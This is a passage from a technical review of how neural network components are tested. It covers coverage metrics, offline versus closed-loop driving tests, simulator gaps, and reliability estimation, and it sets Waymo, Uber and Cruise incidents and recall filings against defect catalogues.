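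The researchers began with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly. They made one set of altered copies that changed the model's answer and another set, with similar alterations, that didn't. For example, replacing "medicine" with "medicwne" changed one answer, while replacing "How" with "Htow" left it the same. They then added each set to the original texts and measured coverage again.

The misclassified texts and the harmless ones raised most coverage scores by almost the same amount. In models of Llama-2's type, neuron boundary coverage rose by 22.1 percentage points with the misclassified texts and by 21.6 points with the harmless ones. Over all models and measures, the average difference was only 0.2 to 0.3 points, depending on which of the study's figures one uses. Many of these differences were statistically significant, so the scores are related to errors, but far too weakly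 to guide a tester.

With a threshold of 0.25, the original texts already activated every neuron in BERT, so the coverage score could not rise. Even with a threshold of 0.75, they activated 83%. Neural Coverage without the correction fell in all 13 comparisons after the researchers added misclassified texts, which supports the criticism by Kim and colleagues.

Coverage was a better indicator of variety. In 26 of 33 settings for classification tasks, it was higher for 5,000 different texts than for either of two sets made by altering a few of them, one equally large and one larger. In 30 of the 33, it was higher for a set with two classes of text than for sets with only one. A tester could use coverage to detect a repetitive test set, though geometric diversity might do the same with less computation. Aghababaeyan and colleagues found hardly any relationship between coverage and geometric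 diversity in images, perhaps because their random test sets differed much less in variety than the sets compared here, some of which were deliberately repetitive.

Ren and colleagues also used coverage to search for errors. A program altered texts at random, for example by replacing words with synonyms. The guided versions of the program kept any text that raised coverage and altered it further.

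| Guidance | Texts that changed the model's answer, out of 10,000 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| All three | 2,045 |

Guidance by neuron coverage alone produced 15 more errors than no guidance, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The three measures together produced 29% more errors, which is a practical gain if the altered texts keep their meaning. Part of this gain may arise because the program alters the kept texts repeatedly, so they drift further from the originals. The study counts wrong answers but doesn't cluster them, so it can't show whether the 456 additional errors reveal any additional weakness.

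### Coverage against defect classes

None of these five studies directly compares coverage with selecting tests by defect class. Pei and colleagues compared their tool with random and adversarial inputs, Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared coverage with input diversity, and Ren and colleagues compared guided with unguided alterations. Kim and colleagues used inserted defects to check an assumption about two test sets, not to compare ways of choosing tests. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues came closest by comparing coverage with a mutation score, but their mutants don't represent entries in a catalogue.

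Sahu and Carlan used both approaches on the same stop-sign recogniser, but their results don't settle which is better, because the images synthesised to fill gaps in neuron coverage may not have shown recognisable signs.

The evidence therefore counts against neuron coverage for choosing natural test images, but it doesn't show that a tester with a defect catalogue would do better. A tester with a large pool of unlabelled images has some reason to prefer a diverse selection, and can combine this with a catalogue by choosing varied images within each defect class, such as stop signs in snow on different streets.

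A direct comparison would also need a fair way to score the methods. Counting clusters of visually similar errors favours a method that selects visually different images. Counting the named conditions in which the component fails, such as snow or glare, favours a tester who chose images by those names. Counting the inserted defects found favours a tester who uses the same catalogue of defects as the mutation tool. The fairest measure would be failures that none of the methods helped to define, such as those that occur after the component goes into use.

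## Whether component test results carry over to the whole system

A pedestrian detector can contribute to a collision only through the rest of the car's system. Its output passes through software that tracks objects, plans a path and controls the brakes, and the car's movement then changes what the camera records next. Neither a good nor a poor component test score is therefore enough to determine whether the car will drive safely.

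### From a missed pedestrian to a collision

Whether a miss matters depends on how long it lasts and how far the car needs to stop. In Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, the stopping distance in metres is

stopping distance = s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction of the road. At 48.29 km/h (30 miles per hour), with a reaction time of one second and dry asphalt (f = 0.75), a car needs about 25.8 metres. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead, and the camera records 30 images a second.

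| | Miss lasts one image | Miss lasts two seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images affected | 1 | 60 |
| Distance the car covers meanwhile | 0.4 m | 26.8 m |
| Distance left at the first detection | 39.6 m | 13.2 m |
| Outcome | The car stops 13.7 m short | The car hits the pedestrian before it starts to brake |

On the same test images, a detector that misses 60 pedestrians for one image each has the same false negative rate as one that misses a single pedestrian for 60 images in a row. Random misses would almost never occur 60 times in a row, but a defect tied to a lasting condition, such as a dark coat at night, can cause such a run. This is a good reason to test by defect class and to record the longest run of misses, or the distance at which the component first reports the object.

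Other parts of the car can compensate when the detector briefly misses a pedestrian. Tracking software may carry the pedestrian's last known position forward, and lidar, which measures distances with laser light, may detect the person independently. A collision can also have causes outside the component. On wet asphalt with f = 0.25, the same car needs 50.7 metres to stop and would hit the pedestrian at about 26 km/h even if the detector made no mistake.

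Vassilev and colleagues account for stopping distance in a component test of stop-sign detection. They require the average confidence of several detectors to exceed a threshold while the car still has room to stop. Such a test can use recorded images, but it assumes that the rest of the car responds as planned.

### Stored images and closed-loop driving

In offline (or open-loop) testing, a network receives stored images, so its outputs don't affect which images it receives next. In online (or closed-loop) testing, the network drives, so each output affects the images that follow. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) compared the two for three networks that steer a car from camera images. They generated 90 scenarios in a driving simulator, enough to cover every combination of values for any two of 32 attributes,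 such as weather and road type.

A network failed a scenario offline if its steering error averaged 2.5° or more, and online if the car strayed about a metre or more from the centre of its lane. The researchers chose the offline limit to match the online one. At 30 km/h a car covers 22.5 metres in 2.7 seconds, and a heading 2.5° off moves it about one metre sideways over that distance.

| Network | Scenarios failed online | Of these, passed offline | Scenarios failed offline only |
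| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autumn | 76 | 40 | 1 |
| Chauffeur | 72 | 57 | 0 |
| Komanda | 76 | 53 | 1 |

Offline testing missed between 53% and 79% of the scenarios that failed online. In one of them, the steering error stayed below 1° in every image, but the small errors accumulated and the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane. Online testing caught all but two of the scenarios that failed offline. Both were close to the limits, and the cars would probably have failed on a longer road.

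The networks failed so often online that predicting failure every time would have been right in at least 80% of scenarios, whereas the offline results were right in only 37% to 54%. Ul Haq and colleagues then used more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation to look for conditions under which offline testing would be enough. The rules they found predicted agreement between offline and online results with at most 71% accuracy.

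A replication, *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2023), came to a different conclusion and identified two weaknesses in the original comparison of offline and online failures. The steering angles treated as correct came from an autopilot that followed its own path, so they didn't fit the images the network saw once the car had drifted from that path. The original study also averaged the error over a whole scenario, which could hide a few seconds of large error before the car left its lane.

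Stocco and colleagues instead examined the images just before each failure. For each one, they found the most similar labelled image in the training data and used its steering angle as the correct answer. Offline and online results now largely agreed, both in a simulator and on a small radio-controlled car. In most image sequences that led to a failure, the offline errors did build up.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The replication shows that the errors are visible offline, but only in images from a drive in which the network has already failed. A tester who has only recordings of a human driver wouldn't have those images, so the original finding still holds for the usual offline test. Its explanation needs correcting, though, because averaging and unsuitable labels hid some of the errors.

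### Newer driving models

Later work mostly confirms that offline scores are an unreliable guide to how the whole system performs. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) found an even weaker correlation between the two in simulation than earlier studies had. It improved the correlation by over 13% with a score based on the network's uncertainty, which is meant to identify when an error is likely to cause trouble.

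For vision-language models, which process both images and text, *DriveHierarchy* (2026) reports rank correlations with closed-loop driving of 0.664 for recognising what is in a scene, 0.596 for combining it into a whole, and 0.418 for higher-level reasoning. *DriveE2E* (2025) is somewhat more favourable to offline testing. The model with the largest offline error also drove worst, and two models that did well offline also drove well. The offline and driving results may have agreed because the test scenes were difficult and varied. The paper still concludes that closed-loop testing is essential.

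*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) suggests why scores diverge. NAVSIM, a widely used offline benchmark, scores plans over four seconds, so it doesn't penalise a slight hesitation. On a route lasting several minutes, the same hesitation can make the car miss a green light, with further consequences. The offline score therefore rewards defensive driving too much and penalises aggressive manoeuvres too little. According to *LaWanle* (2026), even the second version of NAVSIM, which adds views from near the human driver's path, never tests a model on views that result from its own plan.

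Offline error predicts closed-loop failures better among similar networks. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* cites work by the robotaxi company Waymo in which the two followed a regular curve within one family of networks, but not across different designs. Developers can therefore trust an offline comparison of two versions of the same network more than a comparison of two competing designs.

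### Defect classes on a real car

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco's *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) provides the most direct evidence for defect-based testing. They collected 72 artificial disturbances, 41 for cameras and 31 for lidar, in categories such as noise, blur and weather. They first applied the disturbances to recorded data, then checked that they ran fast enough on the car's computers, and finally applied them to the live sensor signals of a full-size Volkswagen Passat driving itself along a 450-metre street.

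Some disturbances that seemed mild in offline tests made the car leave its lane or would have led to a collision, while others that greatly worsened the component's score had little visible effect on the driving. The camera-based steering network could have a low average error despite large swings from one moment to the next. Disturbances consistently made the lidar system detect fewer objects, but this only weakly predicted whether the car would fail.

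A tester who ranks defect classes by how much they lower a component's score may fix the wrong ones first. Sahu and Carlan's result for snow is a reason to test a car in snow, but it doesn't show that snow is more dangerous than a disturbance with a smaller effect on the component's score. The experiment covered only two driving systems on one street at low speed, so the ranking of disturbances might differ elsewhere.

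The same study gives some support to the use of artificial test data. Training the steering network further on artificially disturbed images made it more robust to real rain, glare and sensor faults without making it worse in normal conditions, so the artificial disturbances must have had something in common with the real ones.

### Simulated and generated inputs

Most closed-loop tests take place in simulators, which introduces another source of error. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) note that a simulator can create false confidence by being easier than reality, or raise false alarms by producing failures that don't occur on the road. They reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. Some form of measurement or validation was reported in 94% of them, but only 61 studies combined different kinds of measure,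 such as image quality and driving behaviour. A simulated street can look realistic and still produce the wrong test result, and even those 61 studies don't establish which differences from reality change the result.

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) ran three steering networks on a 1:16 scale car and on a detailed simulation of the same car and track. The predicted steering angles were statistically indistinguishable between the two, but the paths the cars took differed. Corrupted images caused more frequent and more severe failures on the physical car, so the simulator results gave false confidence. Adversarial attacks caused more failures in the simulator, and those failures didn't correlate with the ones on the physical car. The track had no traffic, and a model car is a limited substitute for a real one, but the results suggest that the size and even the direction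 of the gap between simulated and physical results depend on the defect class.

Ul Haq and colleagues also compared offline test results on simulated and real images, matching 92 simulated scenarios to stretches of real video with similar steering. The average errors differed by less than 2.5° in about 96% of the pairs for two of the networks, but in only 66% for Chauffeur, which did worse on the simulated images whenever the results were inconsistent. A simulator that works well for testing one network can therefore produce false alarms for another.

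Generated inputs can also be invalid, either because they show nothing the component could encounter or because they no longer have the label the tester expects. The share of invalid inputs depends heavily on the generator, as the tests from EMBERS and DR-Arena showed, and rates for written questions are a poor guide to rates for traffic images. Testers therefore need to have people judge a random sample from each generator.

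Such a check can show how much a result depends on validity. Suppose the recogniser misses 326 of 1,000 signs with artificial snow, as Sahu and Carlan's rate implies. If 100 signs were unreadable and the recogniser missed them all, it missed 226 of the 900 readable signs, or about 25%. About 300 signs would have to be unreadable for the miss rate on the readable ones to fall to the 3.33% measured without snow. A reviewer looking at 50 images would almost certainly notice a problem of that size.

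### Testing on samples from real use

Operational testing avoids invalid inputs by using data from where the component will be used, but labelling that data is expensive. Li, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, give the example of a hospital that wants to check a tumour detector on its own patients. The hospital can easily collect scans, but finding out whether a tumour is malignant may require a biopsy.

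One method chooses a small set of scans that affects the network's last hidden layer in much the same way as the whole collection. It needed about half as many labels as random sampling for the same precision. A simpler method that sorts inputs by the network's confidence worked well only when the network suited its new environment, because otherwise the confidence values were unreliable too.

A representative sample contains few failures if the network is accurate, so developers learn little about what to repair. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) proposes DeepEST, which looks for failures and estimates accuracy at the same time. After a random first choice, it usually picks inputs that seem likely to fail, for instance because the network's confidence is low or they are far from the training data. One time in five, on average, it picks at random.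 It corrects for this uneven selection by giving less weight to failures among inputs it was more likely to choose. The table shows average results for 200 labelled images. Precision is relative to random sampling, so a value above 1 means a more precise estimate.

| Network and images | True accuracy | Failures found: random | Failures found: DeepEST with confidence | Failures found: DeepEST with confidence and distance | Precision: confidence | Precision: confidence and distance |
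| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConvNet5, digits | 99.1% | 1.9 | 44.6 | 11.9 | 0.81 | 7.9 |
| LeNet5, digits | 98.7% | 2.8 | 65.1 | 24.1 | 0.63 | 16.8 |
| ConvNet12, photographs (10 classes) | 80.7% | 37.9 | 106.1 | 70.8 | 0.63 | 2.8 |
| VGG16, photographs (10 classes) | 93.6% | 12.6 | 85.0 | 24.9 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| VGG16, photographs (100 classes) | 70.5% | 57.3 | 131.2 | 108.7 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

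Guerriero and colleagues summarise the gain as 5 to 30 times more failures, with estimates about as precise as those of existing methods, but their detailed results are less impressive. The version that found the most failures gave a less precise estimate than random sampling for all five networks, and for the two least accurate networks it found only two to three times as many failures. The version that combined confidence and distance was more precise for three networks and less precise for two. A tester can therefore find more failures and get a more precise estimate, but not reliably.

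Random sampling can also mislead, because a small sample from an accurate network may miss its failures. In one series of small samples from the most accurate network, 18 of 30 contained no failures and so suggested an accuracy of 100%. For a safety-critical component, overestimating accuracy is more dangerous than underestimating it.

### Weighting small regions by how often they occur

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, estimate a failure rate by dividing all possible inputs into a very large number of small cells. If Opᵢ is the probability that the next input in real use falls into cell i, and λᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the network gets wrong, the overall failure rate is

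λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

This has the same form as the weighted average over classes in the theory of testing, but the cells are so small that every input in one should have the same correct label. A single labelled image then provides the answer for many slightly altered copies, and the tester can estimate λᵢ by generating copies and counting the errors. The method relies on seven assumptions:

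1. Inputs with different correct labels are at least a certain distance apart, and the data are good enough to estimate that distance.
2. The available data follow the operational profile.
3. All inputs in a sufficiently small cell have the same correct label.
4. The network does better than random guessing in every cell.
5. Inputs are spread evenly within each cell.
6. The estimates of the probabilities and failure rates are independent of one another.
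7. When there are too many cells to test them all, the choice of cells is the main source of uncertainty.

Dong and colleagues admit that the second assumption may fail, because developers usually collect similar numbers of training examples for each class rather than matching realistic proportions. If the data contain no snow, the model gives snowy scenes almost no weight, so a serious weakness in those scenes hardly changes the result.

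The fourth assumption matters most for cells without data. Since nobody has labelled an input there, the method takes the network's own most frequent answer as correct. If the network gives the same wrong answer throughout such a cell, the method counts no errors.

This may explain a puzzling result. In a demonstration with points on a square that could represent red and green traffic lights, the estimated failure rate was 0.49%, although the network misclassified 1.8% of the test points. If the test points also follow the operational profile, both figures measure the same thing and should be close. The published upper limit, 0.4899%, also allows almost no margin for error in the estimate. The published variance would give a limit of about 0.88% under the paper's formula, so the table may mistakenly list standard deviations as variances.

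For images, there are far too many cells to test them all, and only a small share contain plausible pictures. Dong and colleagues therefore use another network to compress each image to a few numbers, estimate the operational profile from those, and test a random selection of cells. They tried this on systems including a simulated underwater vehicle and a real ground robot that recognises traffic signs. These trials show that engineers can apply the method, but Dong and colleagues didn't compare its estimates with a long record of failures in use.

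### Combining the two in a safety argument

The easiest way to combine the approaches is to label images from real use but include a larger share of those that belong to a suspected defect class. Suppose 1% of the stop signs on a route are in snow, and the tester can label 1,000 images. A random sample would include about 10 with snow. If the tester takes 100 with snow and 900 without, and weights the two miss rates by 0.01 and 0.99, the estimate has the same expected value. With the rates that Sahu and Carlan measured, the standard error is about 0.6 percentage points for both samples. The tester gets ten times as many snowy signs without making the estimate worse, provided that the 1% figure is right and someone can find the snowy images without labelling everything.

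The next step is to connect the component's failure rate to accidents. Dong and colleagues identify hazards with HAZOP, a method based on guide words, and then draw a fault tree, a diagram of how failures of parts combine into a failure of the whole system. Engineers can use the tree to derive a failure-rate limit for each component from the highest accident rate they will tolerate.

The calculation is accurate only if it accounts for causes of failure that components share. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of pedestrians. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same person once in 10,000 encounters. Suppose instead that all the misses happen in fog, which affects 2% of encounters, and that in fog each sensor misses half of the pedestrians, independently of the other. Each still misses 1% overall, but both miss the same person in 0.5% of encounters, which is 50 times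 as often. Defect-based tests can help reveal this dependence by testing both sensors under the same condition. In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) describe dependence between backup systems as an open problem.

Zhao and colleagues also propose a way to combine evidence from development with experience in use. The engineers first state how confident they are that the failure rate is below some value. They then update this confidence after a period without failures, always assuming the least favourable distribution that fits their statement. If they have confidence c that the rate is at most a, and need it to be at most b, a larger value, their confidence after n independent uses without a failure is at least

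c(1 − a)ⁿ / [c(1 − a)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − b)ⁿ]

If a is one failure in 100,000 uses and b is one in 10,000, about 8,300 uses without a failure raise an initial confidence of 90% to 95%. Starting from 50%, it takes about 32,700 uses without a failure to reach 95%. This is slightly more than the 30,000 that a purely statistical test would need for 95% confidence, though that test defines confidence differently.

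The saving therefore depends almost entirely on the initial figure. Passing a good set of defect-based tests should make engineers more confident, but they have no accepted way to express that confidence as a percentage. The percentage would depend on how complete the catalogue is, how closely the test images resemble real ones, and whether the tests would have exposed the defects if they had been there. Mutation testing could help check whether the tests expose defects, although inserted defects only partly resemble real ones.

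Repairs create a further difficulty because the calculation assumes that the component and its surroundings stay the same. If a defect-based test finds a weakness and the developers retrain the network, the earlier failure-free uses were of a different network, and it isn't clear how many of them still count. Engineers would do best to finish the defect-based tests and repairs before they start counting, and to leave the network unchanged after that.

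## Records of failures in use

If testing by defect class is worth the effort, the defects it finds should resemble those that later cause failures in use. To check this, researchers need to classify test findings and field failures from the same software using the same set of categories.

### Test findings compared with users' reports

*Finding Faults*, by Ciupa, Meyer and colleagues, compares faults found by automated testing with faults reported by users, in a widely used library of conventional software written in the language Eiffel. Eiffel programmers can attach contracts to their code, which are conditions that inputs and results must satisfy. A tool called AutoTest calls the code with random inputs, mixed with extreme values such as the largest possible integer, and reports a fault when the code breaks a contract or crashes. It found 165 faults in 39 parts of the library. The comparison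 used 28 faults that users had reported over almost three years.

| | Random tests | Users' reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of faults | 165 | 28 |
| Fault is in a contract | 62% | 36% |
| Fault is in the working code | 38% | 64% |
| Contract overlooks extreme or missing values | 30% | 0% |
| Code doesn't handle one of the possible cases | 2% | 25% |
| Code can run forever | 0% | 14% |

They then ran AutoTest only on the parts of the library that users had complained about. It reported 268 faults, although the researchers doubt whether 183 of them are real. The tool found four of the 25 user-reported faults that it could have processed.

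Trying the largest and smallest values is a simple defect model. It helped to expose dozens of faults, but no user had reported any of them. Ciupa and colleagues suggest that users may never encounter such values, may not bother to report the problem, or may avoid inputs that the programmer never meant to allow. Defect-based testing can evidently find many real defects that hardly matter in use, as in the "debugger's nightmare" of Frankl and colleagues.

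In the same study, 13 students also spent two hours looking for faults by hand in three smaller pieces of code. They found 14 faults. AutoTest found nine of these and two that the students missed. The students chose their own methods and worked mostly on different code from the users, so the experiment doesn't show whether people who test from a list of defects find faults more like those that users report. The numbers are also small, and one person sorted all the faults.

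Nobody appears to have published an equivalent study of a neural network. It would need lists of the defects that each test method found in a component and of the defects that caused its failures in use. Companies do not publish the defects found in testing. Some of the defects behind failures in use are public, mainly because the law requires carmakers to report safety defects.

### What a recall filing contains

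In the United States, a manufacturer that decides to recall a vehicle sends a report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes it. The report describes the defect, the events that led to the recall and the remedy. For a robotaxi the remedy is usually new software, so the cars don't have to go back to a workshop. Waymo filed five such reports between December 2025 and November 2026.

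| Subject (recall number) | Date of filing | Vehicles | Events that led to the recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School buses (25E084) | 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | 12 traffic citations |
| Flooded roads (26E026) | 6 May 2026 | 3,791 | 1 car drove into floodwater |
| Freeway construction zones (26E035) | 12 June 2026, amended 2 July | 3,871 | 13 entries |
| Closed freeway lanes (26E086) | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 entries |
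| Manual traffic control | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | 1 collision |

The number of vehicles recalled is a poor measure of how serious a defect is. Waymo's cars share their software, so a recall normally covers every car that can drive without a person in it. The totals have mostly grown with the fleet, from 672 in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) to 1,212 in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025).

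The form has a field for the cause of the defect, but Waymo left it empty in the first three filings in the table. Any explanation has to come from Waymo's own description of the defect or its list of events.

### School buses

Drivers usually have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights go off. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some Waymo cars stopped or began to stop for a bus and then drove on too early.

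A self-driving car's software first perceives the objects around it, then predicts what they will do, and then plans the car's movement. Waymo attributes the failure to prediction and planning. Its cars had long had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted the behaviour of other road users, and as a result it sometimes classified the waiting car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then moved off.

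A test of how well the car recognises school buses would not have exposed this defect, because the car had already responded to the bus. A closed-loop test could have exposed it, but only if it continued until the bus switched off its lights. The defect came from combining an old feature with a new prediction method, which suggests repeating tests of old behaviour after every release, even when the developers have changed something else. Waymo doesn't disclose whether it had such a test.

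Waymo's monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September, and every affected car had new software by 17 November. The company linked 12 citations to the defect and reported no collisions. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* mentions a November 2025 letter in which the school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 incidents.

The incidents continued after the fix. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes one in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up children. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus.

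The two failures look the same to the children, but in the January incident a remote assistant gave the car a wrong answer, and no such error appears in the December filing. The NTSB hasn't yet determined the probable cause. If it was the assistant's answer, no test of the network alone could have found the problem. A tester would have to include the remote assistant in the system and check what the car does when the assistant's advice contradicts its own sensors.

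In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) says that most of the reported violations happened after the fix. That proportion alone doesn't show that the fix failed, because eight weeks passed between the first known event and the end of the update, compared with almost a year afterwards. Even excluding school holidays, most of the violations could have happened after the update if the fix had prevented three quarters of those that would otherwise have occurred. To judge whether the fix worked, NHTSA would need the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus.

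### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and kept going. This account suggests that the fault lay in what the car did after it detected the water, although the report does not explicitly identify perception or planning as the cause.

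At least three defects would fit this description:

- The planning software may have treated possible deep water as a reason to slow down but not to stop.
- The perception software may have detected the water without being able to judge its depth.
- The car may have detected the water too late. With the stopping-distance formula that Vassilev and colleagues use, a reaction time of one second and a wet road, a car needs about 84 metres to stop from 40 miles per hour but only 37 metres from 25.

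The third possibility might explain why the recall concerns only faster roads, but Waymo doesn't give the distance at which the car detected the water. A component test that counted missed floods would have recorded this case as a success unless it also required detection at a minimum distance.

Waymo first responded by changing the operational design domain (ODD), using weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. This reduces the danger but leaves the defect in place, and the cars now depend on somebody predicting where flooding will occur. NHTSA told Waymo to amend its filing, which still lacked a description of the remedy.

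### Construction zones and closed lanes

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists 13 cases of its cars entering freeway construction zones. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs". In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones of a closed lane on 18 May.

For Phoenix, the filing clearly describes a recognition failure. For the Bay Area, Waymo writes that the system gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone, so the defect could be in perception, planning or both. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* mentions only the failure to recognise the closures in its opening sentence, and a reader who classified the case from that sentence would call it a perception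 defect.

New software addressed both possibilities by improving the recognition of construction zones, giving them more priority over other hazards, and slowing the car when it might be inside one. Waymo began the update on 16 June and started returning its cars to freeways on 25 June.

By autumn Waymo's cars were driving into closed lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) says that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Wilkins quotes the phrase "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid", which he attributes to the California Department of Motor Vehicles but links to the recall filing. Judging by that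 wording, the problem again involves both recognising the lane closure and responding to it.

California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. Waymo had no final remedy at the end of November.

### Testing a known class after a fix

By October, Waymo knew the "closed freeway lane" defect class well. It had a recall, a list of incidents and a repair aimed at the problem. The failures still recurred, so having the right defect class in a catalogue is not enough to prevent them.

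One reason may be that the class is defined by its effect. A car can enter a closed lane because it misses a sign on the ramp, misreads a row of cones, or swerves away from something else. A repair for one of these causes may not fix the others. Alternatively, the June repair may have worked until a later release undid it, much as the August 2025 release gave an old feature a new and dangerous effect. The public accounts don't show which of these happened.

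The incidents also make a poor test set. All 13 entries in the first filing fell on three days, and the seven cars in the Bay Area probably encountered much the same cones. Cars that share a defect may all fail when they reach the condition that triggers it. Replaying the 13 recordings after a repair may therefore provide little more evidence than three independent tests.

The formula for random tests requires about 299 independent lane closures without an entry to show with 95% confidence that a repaired car enters fewer than one in 100 closed lanes. The closures should vary in sign type, cone spacing, light and surrounding traffic, in roughly the proportions found on the road. Pair coverage would help find combinations that the test set lacks.

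Waymo hasn't published how many closures it tested before it returned to the freeways. In its school-bus filing, the company mentions "successful validation" of the fix but doesn't describe the validation. The failure at closures may have recurred because Waymo tested them thoroughly but its tests didn't resemble real closures, or because it tested only a few.

### Hidden and unexpected people

The other recall of November 2026 concerned intersections where a person directs traffic. Claims Journal reports that a Waymo car followed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view, and was then involved in a collision. Waymo completed a software update on 6 November. The published accounts don't say whether perception or planning was at fault.

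Zendel and colleagues' catalogue lists one object hiding another as a hazard. In the larger successor to WildDash, this hazard had only a small effect on a network's score, but that test used separate images. A car that can't see the officer for a second has to keep following the last instruction, and a still image can't show whether it does. The tester would need a video in which, for example, a van passes in front of the officer after the signal to stop.

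According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, after the child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. The child had minor injuries. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for a street near a school at drop-off time. There may be no perception defect, because no camera could have seen the child through the SUV. In that case, the question is whether the car should have slowed down because a child might appear.

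Two older accidents are better documented. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and with each change it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The car was travelling at about 70 km/h and was some 109 metres away when it first detected her. By the same formula, it needed about 46 metres to stop on dry asphalt.

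The NTSB named the probable cause as the safety operator's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone. Its technical findings involve both perception and prediction. A tester could have built a defect class from the missing assumption alone, by asking how the system would respond to a person outside a crosswalk.

In October 2023 a driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. In its recall of 950 vehicles, Cruise explained that the perception software had mistaken the impact for a side collision. The planned response to a side collision was to leave the traffic lane, which in this case made the consequences worse.

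### The cases in the catalogues

The table compares these nine cases with both kinds of catalogue. The taxonomy of Humbatova and colleagues represents the developers' side, and CV-HAZOP and the safety concerns listed by Willers and colleagues represent safety analysis. "Unclear" means the public account doesn't give enough detail to choose an entry.

| Case | Explanation in the official or press account | Developers' catalogue | Safety-analysis catalogues |
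| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School buses, 2025 | Prediction and planning | Unclear | No match |
| School bus, January 2026 | No official cause yet; an assistant gave a wrong answer | No match | No match |
| Flooded road, 2026 | Neither named; the car slowed after detecting water | Unclear | No match |
| Construction zones, spring 2026 | Perception, planning or both | Unclear | Loose match: data don't represent the real world |
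| Closed lanes, autumn 2026 | Recognition and avoidance | Unclear | Loose match: data don't represent the real world |
| Manual traffic control, 2026 | Neither named; something hid the officer | Unclear | Match: one object hides another |
| Child near a school, 2026 | No cause stated | Unclear | Match: one object hides another |
| Uber, 2018 | Perception, prediction and an inattentive operator | No match | Loose match: behaviour in rare critical situations |
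| Cruise, 2023 | Perception and the response to it | Unclear | Match: one object hides another |

None of the nine cases clearly matches an entry in the developers' catalogue, mostly because the catalogue lists causes, such as wrong labels or an unsuitable loss function, while the companies' filings describe what the car did. The construction-zone failures could have come from a shortage of training images with cones, but they could equally have come from a hand-written rule. Waymo doesn't disclose which parts of its software are neural networks, so some of these cases may not involve a defect in a trained component.

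The safety-analysis catalogues do better, with three matches and three loose ones. The loose matches mean little, because almost any failure to recognise something could come under "data don't represent the real world". Even the three closer matches are only to a condition in the scene. In the case of the child in Santa Monica, that condition may have made the accident unavoidable at the car's speed.

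In each case without a match, the car responded to the hazard at first, then drove on. CV-HAZOP covers the path from the light source to the vision algorithm, so it has no entries for what happens afterwards. The same guide-word method would also work for the car's actions. "Braking" paired with "less" describes the flooded-road case, "waiting" with "too short" describes the school-bus case, and "advice" with "wrong" describes the remote-assistant case.

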